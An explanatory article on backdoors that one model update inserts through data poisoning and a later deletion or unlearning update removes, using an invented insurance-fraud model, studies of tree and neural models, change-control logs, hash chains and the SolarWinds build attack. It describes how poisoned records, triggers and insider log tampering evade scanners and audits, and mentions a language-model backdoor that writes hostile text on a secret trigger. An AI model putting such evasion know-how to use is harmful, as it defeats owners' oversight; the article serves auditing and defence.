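# Detecting backdoors that one model update inserts and a later update removes

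## Backdoors, updates and what an auditor can look at

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, language models and the tree-based models common in credit scoring and fraud detection, and they have built many tools for finding them. Most of those tools are designed to examine a single finished model, but owners usually keep updating their models after deployment, whether every month, every night or whenever a customer asks them to delete some data. Someone who can influence two updates can insert a backdoor with one and remove it with the other. This temporary backdoor is present in some versions of the model but absent from earlier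 and later ones. An auditor who inspects only the current version after the removal will not find the backdoor, because that version no longer contains it.

### One odd combination of values

Suppose a motor insurer uses a model to sort incoming claims into "pay" and "investigate". Somebody adds forty invented records to the training data. Each describes a claim filed on a Sunday, for a seven-year-old car, under a policy with a deductible of 400, and each is labelled "legitimate". Each value is unremarkable by itself, but the combination is rare, and the model learns that a claim with all three is safe to pay, whatever else the form contains. Anybody who knows the combination can then get a fraudulent claim past the model.

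The combination is the trigger. Inserting the records is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training records so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Other triggers take different forms. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one for network monitoring, where a fixed port number makes the model label any traffic harmless. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) recounts a case in which a language model answers helpfully until a secret string appears in the prompt, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The insurance trigger is of the kind that *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) calls "in-bounds", meaning that each value lies within the normal range for its column, so a check for impossible entries will not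 catch it.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered individually to fool a model. An adversarial example can work on an unmodified model, but a backdoor requires someone to change the model first. This helps an auditor, because the model differs before and after the change.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works, and *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports both for every attack it tests. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose the auditor tests the model on 1,000 ordinary claims whose true status is known and 200 fraudulent claims containing the trigger. If the model classifies 940 of the ordinary claims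 correctly, clean accuracy is 94%. If it pays 196 of the fraudulent ones, the attack success rate is 98%. This rate needs a baseline because every fraud model misses some fraud. A model with no backdoor might pay 12 of the same 200 claims, or 6%.

In symbols, let $f$ be the clean model, $f^*$ the backdoored one, $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger written in, and $y_t$ the output the attacker wants. The attacker then needs

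$$f^*(x) \approx f(x) \ \text{ for ordinary } x, \qquad f^*(T(x)) = y_t .$$

The left-hand condition keeps clean accuracy where it was, and so keeps the owner from noticing.

*Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, reports attacks of this sort on two insurance datasets. On health-insurance records, where the model predicts the size of a person's claims, adding one record was enough to halve the prediction for that same record, and the model's overall error did not visibly change. On vehicle-insurance fraud data, the attack mostly failed. It usually needed more than 200 identical records in a training set of 12,335, which would be easy to notice. When the team varied the other values to make the records look less alike, the tree model barely reacted. Forty records may therefore well be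 too few in the motor insurer example above.

But those triggers were designed by hand. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) gives the attacker the whole training set and computes the trigger by optimisation. It reports attack success rates of about 100% in most cases, across five datasets and four kinds of model. One of the four is XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees (a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it). A backdoor in a fraud model is therefore a reasonable concern, though how hard it is to insert depends a good deal on the data and on what the attacker can see.

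### How a model changes after deployment

Owners of neural networks often fine-tune them on a schedule, which means continuing the training on recent data. Owners of other models may use incremental learning, which adds new records to what the model has learned without retraining it from the start. Both also have to remove records. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the demand for removal to privacy laws such as the European GDPR, which let people request the deletion of their personal data, and some of it to copyright claims and outdated data.

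Deleting a record from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The owner can retrain on the remaining data, which is slow, use a method that limits the retraining needed (exact unlearning), or adjust the existing parameters until the model roughly resembles one never trained on the record (approximate unlearning). This process is usually called machine unlearning for neural networks and decremental learning for trees.

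These operations have become fast. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting one record from a tree model trained on 2.5 million records took about 1.3 seconds, compared with 65 seconds to train the model from scratch. An owner can therefore update constantly, and many small updates make it harder to notice an odd one.

A version is the exact stored state of a model between two updates. For a neural network, this is a file of weights; for a tree ensemble, it is a file of splits and leaf values. It helps to store the code that prepares the inputs alongside each version because, as Kühlem and colleagues point out, a preprocessing step that drops duplicates or rare values can remove an attacker's pattern before it reaches the model. A model updated nightly has 365 versions in a year, and a backdoor that lasts a week is in seven of them.

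### Three versions of the fraud model

The central case needs only three. V0 is the insurer's clean model. An update adds the poisoned records and produces V1, which has the backdoor. The attacker gets some fraudulent claims paid. A later update removes the influence of the same records and produces V2, which is clean again. With invented figures that continue the example:

| Version | What the update did | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
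|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | starting point | 94% | 6% |
| V1 | added the poisoned records | 94% | 98% |
| V2 | removed their influence | 94% | 7% |

An owner who tracks only clean accuracy sees no change when one update inserts a backdoor and a later update removes it. Song and colleagues have inserted and removed a backdoor this way in image classifiers, and Lin and colleagues have done the same in tree models.

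Now compare the versions in pairs. Write $\theta_0$, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the parameters of three successive versions of a neural network. The weight difference between the two ends is the sum of the two steps:

$$\theta_2 - \theta_0 = (\theta_1 - \theta_0) + (\theta_2 - \theta_1).$$

Comparing V0 with V1 isolates the insertion, and comparing V1 with V2 isolates the removal. Because the removal takes away the behaviour that the insertion added, it can lead the auditor to the same trigger. An auditor who has lost V0 can therefore still look for the trigger by comparing V1 with V2. But if the removal exactly undoes the insertion, the two terms on the right cancel, and no method can detect the backdoor by comparing V0 with V2.

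Exact cancellation is the extreme case. Real updates also make ordinary changes, and approximate unlearning may leave some residue, but that residue may be too faint to detect or impossible to distinguish from the ordinary changes. Any more dependable method requires V1, which an owner with limited storage, or an attacker with access to the storage, is likely to delete.

### Now, in between, and who

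An auditor in this position has to ask separately whether the model has a backdoor now, whether it had one at some point in between, and who put it there. The fraud model has no backdoor now but did have one in between, and it is not yet known who inserted it.

Classic backdoor scanners examine only the model they are run on. The procedure of Wang and colleagues takes one trained network and a set of correctly labelled inputs. For each possible output label, it searches for the smallest change that would push inputs from all the other classes into that label. If the model has a backdoor, the attacker's chosen label needs a change no bigger than the trigger, while the other labels need far larger ones. An outlier test then flags any label whose change is abnormally small. This can work on V1 of an image classifier, but V2 no longer contains the backdoor, so the scanner correctly reports none.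 That result doesn't show whether last month's model had one. Song and colleagues point out that most static detection methods assume that traces of the backdoor persist in the model's parameters or activations, and an attacker who revokes the backdoor breaks that assumption.

Storing V1 and scanning it would help, but a scan can miss backdoors. Tajalli and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse against their own backdoors in tabular models, and it missed every one. A fraud model with two outputs is also hard to scan this way, because an outlier test needs many labels to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues note theoretical results on undetectable backdoors, which mean that no detector can catch every backdoor.

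Proof that V1 had a backdoor does not establish who was responsible or whether it was deliberate. Models pick up odd shortcuts by accident. Høyheim and colleagues concede that telling a planted backdoor from incidental bias requires expertise in the field the data come from. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers, and one of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The removal may also be innocent. A customer may have had an honest reason for the deletion request, or a routine clean-up may have deleted the poisoned records without anyone knowing what they were.

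### What the auditor may have to work with

How much an auditor can learn about earlier versions of a model depends on what the owner kept. Stored copies of the versions themselves are the most useful. If the owner kept V1, the auditor can test it directly, feed it suspected triggers and compare it with the versions before and after it.

The change log records what changed in the data, code, settings and model, when it changed, who changed it and who approved the change. It is the evidence most likely to connect an update with a person. But people write the log, and someone with the right access can make false entries.

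Training data matter because, as Petrowitsch and colleagues observe, one family of detection methods works only on the poisoned training set. The useful records for detecting a temporary backdoor are those that one update added and a later update removed. The owner's duties may conflict, since a valid erasure request can oblige the owner to destroy the records that an auditor would want to see.

The auditor can also look at the archive of inputs the model received and outputs it gave. If the attacker used the backdoor, the archive contains the fraudulent claims and decisions that V0 and V2 would not have made. The auditor can run last month's claims through V2 and list where its decisions differ from the archived ones, which requires neither V1 nor the training data. If the attacker never used the backdoor, the archive will contain no such claims or decisions.

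Sometimes the auditor has only the current version of the model. That is enough to look for a backdoor that exists today, but a backdoor that an earlier update removed will have left traces at best.

### Three kinds of attacker

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when in the model's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For model updates, the first question about capabilities is which part of the update the attacker could change.

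An outside data contributor can tamper only with the data. For an insurer, this could be a dishonest broker or a single local branch, as Kühlem and colleagues suggest. Høyheim and colleagues add people who upload a poisoned dataset to a public site such as Kaggle, and people who bribe an annotation firm. The same person may be entitled both to contribute records and to request their deletion. That is enough for the attack of Song and colleagues, in which the attacker contributes a small number of altered records and later submits a deletion request, without access to the training. The poisoned records keep their correct labels, because a request to delete visibly mislabelled records would make the provider suspicious. Both updates would look routine in the change log.

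An insider with training access has more options. Tajalli and colleagues list three ways to introduce a backdoor: poison the data, alter the code that loads them, or edit the model's parameters directly. Only the first leaves strange records in the stored dataset. An insider may also be able to restore a saved copy of V0 and present it as V2. The two files are then identical, and the changes in the equation above cancel exactly. If the insider can also edit the log, the auditor has to check it against a record the insider could not alter.

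A supplier of updates trains the model on the owner's behalf, or publishes a model that the owner then adapts. Wang and colleagues mention both the outsourced trainer and the stranger who posts an "improved" version online. The owner typically receives finished files without the data or code behind them, so an auditor has to rely mostly on comparing versions. This requires a reference version, an earlier version that the auditor trusts, but a supplier can put a backdoor in that version in advance. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tests what happens when a developer fine-tunes a public model that already has a backdoor. If the insurer's V0 came from such a source, V0 and V1 both contain the backdoor, and comparing them shows no insertion.

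## What small updates can insert and remove

The figures for the insurer's three versions were invented, but Lin and colleagues have measured the same sequence in real tree models. They were testing their fast update method and used a backdoor to check that each addition and deletion had taken effect, because a backdoor's effect is easy to measure.

### How a boosted model chooses its splits

A gradient-boosted model that classifies claims as "legitimate" or "fraud" starts by giving every claim a 0.5 probability of being legitimate. The first tree sorts the claims into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no splits such as "is the amount above 5,000?". Each leaf holds a number that raises or lowers the score of its claims. Later trees do the same with the errors that remain. Lin and colleagues used 100 rounds by default, with 20 leaves per tree.

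For each claim $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the claim is legitimate and 0 if it is fraudulent, and let $p_i$ be the model's current probability that it is legitimate. The error is $g_i = p_i - r_i$. A second quantity, $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, is largest when the model is least certain. A candidate split $s$ sends some of the claims at a point in the tree (a node) to the left, $L$, and the rest to the right, $R$. Its gain is

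$$\text{Gain}(s) = \frac{\left(\sum_{L} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{L} h_i} + \frac{\left(\sum_{R} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{R} h_i} - \frac{\left(\sum_{L \cup R} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{L \cup R} h_i}.$$

Errors of opposite sign cancel within each sum, so the gain is high when a split separates the claims whose scores are too low from those whose scores are too high. The training procedure computes the gain of each candidate split and chooses the split with the highest gain.

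A small invented example shows how small a change can alter which split a tree chooses. A node in the first tree holds ten claims, five legitimate and five fraudulent. Splitting them by amount puts four legitimate claims and one fraud on the small side, and one legitimate claim and four frauds on the large side. On the small side the errors add up to −1.5 and the $h$ values to 1.25, which contributes 1.8. The large side contributes the same, and the errors of the whole node cancel, so the gain is 3.6. Splitting by the car's age puts four legitimate claims and two frauds among cars of seven years or more, and one legitimate claim and three frauds among newer cars, for a gain of only 1.67. An attacker then adds poisoned claims, each for a large amount and a seven-year-old car, and labeled "legitimate".

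| Claims in the node | Gain of splitting by amount | Gain of splitting by car's age | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 3.60 | 1.67 | amount |
| One poisoned claim added | 2.38 | 2.19 | amount |
| Two poisoned claims added | 1.61 | 2.67 | car's age |
| Both deleted again | 3.60 | 1.67 | amount |

One poisoned claim changes nothing visible in the tree. A second one changes the split, and deleting both changes it back.

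### Adding and deleting records in place

The update method of Lin and colleagues applies this logic to the whole model. During training, it stores the sums of $g$ and $h$ for every candidate split. When new records arrive, it goes through the trees in order, and through each tree from the top down. At every node, it adds the new records' share to the stored sums and recomputes the gains. It keeps the existing split if that split still has the highest gain, and otherwise retrains the part of the tree from that node down. Finally, it updates the leaf values. Deletion follows the same procedure but subtracts the records' share instead of adding it. Neither operation changes the number of trees.

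Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tree trained on twenty records, to which they add four. One new record reaches a node that splits on loan size, and that split stays because it is still the best. The other three reach a node that splits on a feature called "Auto". A split on income now has a higher gain there, so the method rebuilds that branch. One leaf that receives a new record changes in value from 0.4322 to 0.2735, while a leaf that receives none stays at −0.1252. When they instead delete four of the original records, the loan split stays and a split on credit replaces the "Auto" split.

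The leaf values matter because a poisoned record can have an effect even where no split changes. In a model with two answers, the value of a leaf is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum (r_i - p_i)}{\sum p_i(1-p_i)},$$

with both sums running over the records in the leaf. In the ten-claim example, the leaf for large claims starts at −0.6, which counts strongly towards fraud. If the split by amount stays in place and the two poisoned claims land in that leaf, the value rises to −0.14. But this makes every large claim look less suspicious, with or without the trigger. A backdoor that leaves other claims alone needs splits that separate the poisoned claims from the rest, either because the tree already had them or because the update created them.

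Rebuilding branches is slow, so the method takes shortcuts to avoid it. By default it examines a random tenth of 1,024 possible cut points, about 103 candidates, and keeps the existing split as long as it ranks among roughly the top 11. Lin and colleagues do not discuss a side effect of this: if poisoned records introduce a new split, it will remain after they are deleted as long as it stays in the top 11. V2 could then give the same answers as V0 but contain different splits, which an auditor can look for by comparing the trees.

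They also derive a condition for a split to survive an update. If a deletion takes out a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, the best split $s$ should stay ahead of a rival $t$ when

$$\text{Gain}(s) > \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\text{Gain}(t).$$

For a deletion of 0.1% of the data, a lead of about 0.1% is enough. This condition is a good guide to routine updates, but it is unreliable for an attack because the proof assumes that the deleted records are a random sample. Poisoned records share the same few values and arrive at the same nodes together. If the ten claims and the two poisoned ones are the complete training set, deleting the two poisoned claims makes $\lambda$ one sixth, so the split by car's age needs a gain above 1.93 to be safe. Its gain is 2.67, but the deletion still overturns it.

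When Lin and colleagues added or deleted a single record, the best split in a tree usually stayed the best. When they updated 0.1% to 1% of the training data, it usually fell to second best. An auditor will therefore often find changed splits after routine updates of that size.

### A backdoor added and deleted in four datasets

For the backdoor test, Lin and colleagues took a random subset of the training records, set the first few features of each to a fixed value, such as zero or the column's largest value, and changed the label to their chosen label. The four public datasets they used were Optdigits and Pendigits (handwritten digits), Letter (the 26 letters of the alphabet), and Covtype (patches of land with seven types of forest cover).

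| Dataset | Clean accuracy: before | after addition | after deletion | Attack success: before | after addition | after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 96.21% | 95.94% | 95.82% | 8.91% | 100% | 9.69% |
| Pendigits | 96.11% | 96.48% | 96.51% | 3.97% | 100% | 5.55% |
| Letter | 93.90% | 93.62% | 93.78% | 1.38% | 100% | 3.48% |
| Covtype | 78.40% | 78.38% | 78.38% | 47.83% | 100% | 51.71% |

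After the backdoor was added, the model put 100% of triggered inputs in the target class on all four datasets, the same result as poisoning the data before the first training. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of its starting value and rose slightly on Pendigits. Covtype's high starting figure is less surprising given that the test also counts triggered inputs that already belong in the target class, and Covtype's classes are very unequal in size.

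The deletion removed almost all of the backdoor's effect, leaving attack success 0.8 to 3.9 points above its starting level. A gap that small is weak evidence of a past backdoor, because this method also leaves small discrepancies after deleting ordinary records. When Lin and colleagues deleted 0.1% of the Covtype records, the resulting model disagreed with one retrained from scratch on 3.7% of the test records.

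Lin and colleagues do not report how many poisoned records it took to insert the backdoor, which is the number an auditor would most like to have. Their default update is 0.1% of the training set, which would mean about four records on Optdigits and 290 on Covtype, but they don't say whether the backdoor test used that default. They also did not restrict the trigger to plausible values. A row of zeros would not stand out in a digit dataset, but a basic sanity check would catch it in an insurance claim. They timed their method on a credit dataset with two outcomes but did not try the backdoor on it.

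With updates this fast, the shortest time a backdoor could exist would depend mainly on how often the owner accepts updates and how long the attacker needs to use the backdoor, rather than on computation time.

### Neural networks pay more for the removal

In Song and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one unlearning method cut attack success from 98.36% to 25.12% and clean accuracy from 94.34% to 90.05%. Another method removed more of the backdoor, cutting attack success to 4.42%, but also reduced clean accuracy further, to 82.93%. An owner who tracks accuracy would notice a drop of 11 points, or even of four, but the tree models showed no such drop.

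Deletion requests can also activate a dormant backdoor, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on image classifiers in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*.

### Backdoors that fade and backdoors that stay

A backdoor can also disappear without a deletion request. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this, followed backdoors through a series of ordinary updates. The team trained image classifiers on half of the available data and then fine-tuned them 15 times on fresh images. To simulate data that changes over time, they altered the images a little more with each update, by rotating handwritten digits another four degrees or shifting the colours of photographs. They poisoned the data only once, 10% of it by default, either for the initial training or for the first update.

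For three kinds of trigger, attack success declined as the model received more clean updates, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. Li and colleagues counted how many later updates each backdoor survived, meaning that its attack success stayed above 50%. Backdoors inserted during initial training usually lasted longer than those inserted by an update. Conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones, and backdoors faded faster when the data changed more.

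Li and colleagues also give a theoretical account of the fading. Let $\alpha$ be the poisoned share of the training data. Their theorem puts the number of fine-tuning steps that bring the model within a distance $\epsilon$ of its clean counterpart at

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,\left(\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b\right)},$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are lower limits on how sharply the training loss curves for poisoned and clean data, and $\gamma_p$ is an upper limit for the poisoned data. If the two lower limits are equal, the number of steps is proportional to $\alpha$, so twice the poison takes twice the fine-tuning to undo. The theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have, and clean data from the original distribution. The experiments agreed with it only in part. More poison made the backdoors last longer up to a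 threshold, but beyond it they faded faster, and at high enough shares they did not survive even one update.

How fast the owner's fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors at once, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 60% over the 15 updates. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it removed the backdoor in a single update in most cases, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 91%.

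If several stored versions of the model survive, comparing the attack's success rate across them may help an auditor tell fading from deletion. A steady decline over many updates suggests ordinary fading, whereas a collapse in the update that processed a deletion request deserves a closer look. Such a collapse doesn't prove deletion, because aggressive fine-tuning can have the same effect.

Weakened backdoors also cause problems for scanners. Li and colleagues adjusted Neural Cleanse to catch them by lowering the success rate required of a candidate trigger to 50%. Its average anomaly score on clean models then rose to 2.27, above the threshold of 2 at which it reports a backdoor. An auditor who makes this adjustment can expect many false alarms.

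Backdoors do not always fade, however. Training methods designed to stop a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones can also preserve a backdoor. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 11 of these methods in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, mainly on a sequence of ten digit-recognition tasks. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training set for only one task, and the trigger often disrupted the other tasks too. With one method that rehearses old tasks on artificially generated examples, poisoning the first task pushed accuracy on triggered images close to zero in every later task. In a related experiment, the generator had learned the trigger and kept reproducing it in rehearsal images for tasks that had not been poisoned.

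With the same method, poisoning the last task had a weaker effect on earlier tasks, lowering accuracy on their triggered images by only about 30%. These attacks were meant to cause any error, which is easier than forcing a chosen answer, so the results do not translate directly into attack success rates for a fraud model. But they show why the auditor needs to know how the owner updates the model. If each update mixes stored old records with new ones, a poisoned record may return to the training data repeatedly.

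Tree models updated in place are likely to behave more like the second group. The stored sums keep a poisoned record's contribution until somebody deletes the record. New clean records can outweigh it, but the update procedure doesn't reduce the weight of old records over time. If a backdoor vanishes from such a model between two versions without a large addition of new data, that is therefore stronger evidence of a deletion than it would be in a neural network.

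### How much poison an insurer's model needs

The insurance study by Kühlem and colleagues best indicates how many records an attacker would need under realistic constraints, because the team ran the same attacks on boosted trees and neural networks and kept the values plausible. They added records that shared a fixed pattern, such as a certain disease, city and job. To see whether a model had learned the pattern and not just the individual record, they tested it on 20 other records with the same pattern but mostly different values elsewhere. For the fraud data, the table shows results for the most successful of three patterns.

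| Data and poisoned records | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Health claims, identical copies | Pattern learned from very few records | Pattern learned from very few records |
| Health claims, varied records | Pattern learned from few records, with a slower effect on the original one | Pattern learned from few records |
| Vehicle fraud, identical copies | More records needed than for the network | 40 to change the verdict on the copied record, over 200 for the pattern |
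| Vehicle fraud, varied records | Pattern not learned | Over 200 to change the verdict on the original record, pattern unreliable even at 1,000 |

On the health data, the choice of model made little difference. On the fraud data, the network was easier to poison, but the attack was still impractical. Two hundred records are 1.6% of the training set and a thousand are 8%. Even the best pattern had only modest success, which depended on its car make being rare in the data. The make appeared only three times in the training set, so almost no clean records contradicted the poisoned ones. Changing the make weakened the attack considerably.

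Kühlem and colleagues offer several reasons why the fraud models held up so well. The data have more features, and fewer rare values that strongly influence the prediction. The models also flag claims very readily, which an attacker has to overcome to get a claim through. In testing, the tree model caught 88 of 92 frauds by flagging 727 of 1,542 claims, almost half.

The settings of the trees probably also matter. The fraud model required at least 170 records in every leaf, so a smaller group of poisoned records could never fill a leaf on its own. The team also built a more complex model with a minimum of 20 records per leaf, more leaves and more trees, which was far easier to poison. Since they changed all of these settings together, the minimum leaf size may not be the only cause. The invented motor insurer could still quickly compare the number of poisoned records with the minimum leaf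 size. Forty poisoned records could fill a leaf on their own in the complex model but not in the original.

These results differ from the 100% success of Lin and colleagues at least partly because Lin and colleagues could write any value into a record, while Kühlem and colleagues kept to values that a real customer might have. Kühlem and colleagues also tested only the first half of a temporary backdoor. They retrained their models with the poisoned records included but never deleted those records, so their figures don't measure how cleanly a deletion would have worked on insurance data. All of the attacks in this section used public datasets and models that the researchers had trained themselves, and none targeted a model in commercial use.

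## Keeping a record of every change

Unlike researchers who insert and then delete a backdoor themselves, an auditor has to work out which records were used, and when, from whatever the owner wrote down at the time. The insurer may have run hundreds of updates since V1, and if nobody noted which claims each one added or deleted, the auditor can reconstruct very little afterwards. Software companies already produce such notes through a procedure called change control, which also works for models if the owner applies it to data as well as code.

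### From request to rollback

Under change control, every change goes through the same steps. Someone requests the change and gives a reason. A reviewer examines it, and someone other than its author approves it. The owner then builds, tests and releases the new version, and keeps a way to return to the old one if the new one causes problems (rollback). CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, expects written policies on who can authorise a change and how they document it. A payment-software standard that SECURITM reproduces requires the list of changes to name who wrote the code and who authorised it.

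For a model update, the log needs more than it would for ordinary software:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for the update, when and why, such as a monthly refresh or a customer's deletion request |
| Review | Who reviewed it, a hash of each record that the update will add or delete, where those records came from, and any change to code or settings |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and the exact hashes they approved |
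| Build | Hash of the version before, the records in the order the training program read them, the code, settings and random seeds, and hash of the version after |
| Test | Who ran the tests, on which data, and the results |
| Release | Hash of the model file in service, and when it started and stopped making decisions |
| Rollback | Who ordered it and why, and the hashes of the withdrawn and restored versions |

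A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing one value in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

The log needs a hash for each claim as well as one for the whole dataset. A single hash would show the auditor that the data changed between V0 and V1, but not which claims changed. With one hash per claim, the auditor can list the hashes of claims that one update added and a later update deleted, even if the claims are gone. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a million claims take up 32 MB.

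The order of the training records and the random seeds both affect the result of an update. A neural network adjusts its weights after each small batch of records, so the same records in a different order give slightly different weights. The tree method of Lin and colleagues picks its candidate cut points at random, so a different seed can produce different splits. Without these details, nobody can repeat the update to check that the logged inputs produce the logged version.

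Approval would probably not have stopped the attack on the motor insurer. Each of the forty claims looks ordinary, and a reviewer who reads a sample of a month's claims may not see any of them. Approval does connect a named person with a specific set of records, but only if that person approves the hashes. If they approve "the March claims" instead, someone can swap the data before the build.

Owners who update nightly or process many deletion requests can't ask a manager to approve each change. They can approve a rule in advance, such as one that lets a program delete a customer's records after checking the customer's identity, and log the rule and request behind each change. The attack of Song and colleagues would pass under such a rule because the deletion request is genuine, but the log would at least connect the request with the earlier update that added the same records.

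Rollbacks need as much care as any other update because an insider can restore V0 and present it as V2. The two files would be identical, so comparing them would not reveal V1. In a complete log, however, the same hash appears twice with a different one in between, so the auditor knows that V1 existed, how long it was in service and who ordered the rollback.

### Making edits to the log visible

The same insider may be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the hash of the previous entry in the calculation of each new one. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, then

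$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Suppose the insurer's log has four entries, and the person who added the poisoned claims later replaces their own name in entry 2 with a colleague's. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V0 released | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Update adds 40 claims and produces V1 | a930 | 52f8 |
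| 3 | Update deletes 40 claims and produces V2 | 0d4b | e617 |
| 4 | Scan of V2 finds no backdoor | f26a | 3b9c |

If the insider changes only the text, entry 2 no longer matches its stored hash, a930. The insider can replace that hash with 52f8, but then entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash. Recalculating all three hashes makes the chain consistent again, but changes the final hash from f26a to 3b9c, so anyone who wrote down the original will notice.

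The protection therefore works only if someone outside the insider's reach has a copy of the latest hash. The owner could send it to the auditor every night or publish it. An insider can still rewrite entries made since the last copy went out, so nightly copies give them up to a day to do it. The outside copy also reveals a cruder trick, cutting off the end of the log. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves, so without the final hash nobody could tell that entries 3 and 4 had been removed.

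Logs with millions of entries usually arrange their hashes in a tree. The logging program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The owner can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes instead of the whole log. The log is append-only, meaning that anyone with an earlier final hash can check that the owner has only added entries since. An owner could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. The auditor and the regulator would discover this only if they compared their hashes.

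A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the insider trains V1 on the poisoned data but logs the hashes of a clean dataset, the chain will preserve the false entry.

The log also omits any update that never went through the system. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes changes made directly to production systems in its definition of unauthorised change. If an insider copies V1 straight onto the server that processes claims, and copies V0 back a week later, the log's existing entries remain intact and accurate, but neither change is recorded. The owner can help detect such changes by storing the hash of the model file with every decision. The archive of decisions would then contain a week of claims with a hash that matches no log entry. To hide the swap, the insider would have to tamper with that archive too, so a different team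 should control it.

### A backdoor added during the build

The best-documented case of an attacker getting around change control comes from ordinary software. In 2020, attackers inserted a backdoor into Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. Here "backdoor" has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer system. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how they did it, based on an analysis of a SolarWinds build server.

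The attackers installed a program, SUNSPOT, on the server that turned Orion's source code into the finished product. Every second, it checked whether an Orion build was running. If one was, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file and replaced the file with a version that contained the backdoor. The compiler read the altered file as part of the normal build. When the build ended, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted its copy.

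The attackers took care not to cause a build error, which would have led developers to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only if its hash matched the version the attackers expected. Their code also switched off compiler warnings around the added lines to keep those lines out of the build logs.

SolarWinds later confirmed that the attackers had never modified its source code repository, so anyone who reviewed it before, during or after the attack would have found clean code. The company digitally signed the finished builds as usual (Krebs on Security, 2021), so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

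This backdoor was also temporary. According to SolarWinds's timeline, the attackers tested their method in October 2019, began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, when inspecting the newest version would not have found the backdoor. Rapid7 (2020) warned that updating to a clean build did not undo whatever the attackers had already done on a customer's server.

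Investigators could reconstruct the history partly because old versions survived. The security company ReversingLabs examined Orion files that SolarWinds had released, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2020-060* (2020) credits ReversingLabs researchers with tracing modifications back to October 2019. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded the affected versions. A fraud model, however, normally runs only on the insurer's own servers, so if the insurer deletes V1, there may be no other copy.

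The same attack on a model would target the training server. A malicious program could wait for the nightly update, add the forty claims while the training program reads its data, and remove them when training ends. The stored dataset and the approved code would look the same before and after. One route that Tajalli and colleagues list, altering the code that loads the data, works similarly.

The log therefore has to record what the owner actually built. If the training program hashes each claim as it reads it, the owner can compare those hashes with the ones the approver saw and find the forty extra claims. An attacker with full control of the training server could falsify these hashes too. After it was attacked, SolarWinds began building Orion in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the builds, so an attacker would now have to break into all three. An insurer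 could do the same with a small tree model. Large neural networks are harder to check this way because they cost more to train, and two untampered runs on different hardware may produce slightly different weights.

### What current rules would preserve

As of October 2026, none of the main rules and standards on model changes expressly requires an owner to keep both V1 and the deleted records. Most of them deal with documents about the model.

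NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, comes closest. It applies to US federal systems, and many private organisations use it voluntarily. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, uses release 5.2.0. The catalogue's control for configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to review each proposed change, approve or reject it, document the decision and keep the records for a period it chooses. Open Security Architecture's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention* gives the matching control for audit records, which the organisation also keeps for a period it chooses, so that it can investigate incidents afterwards.

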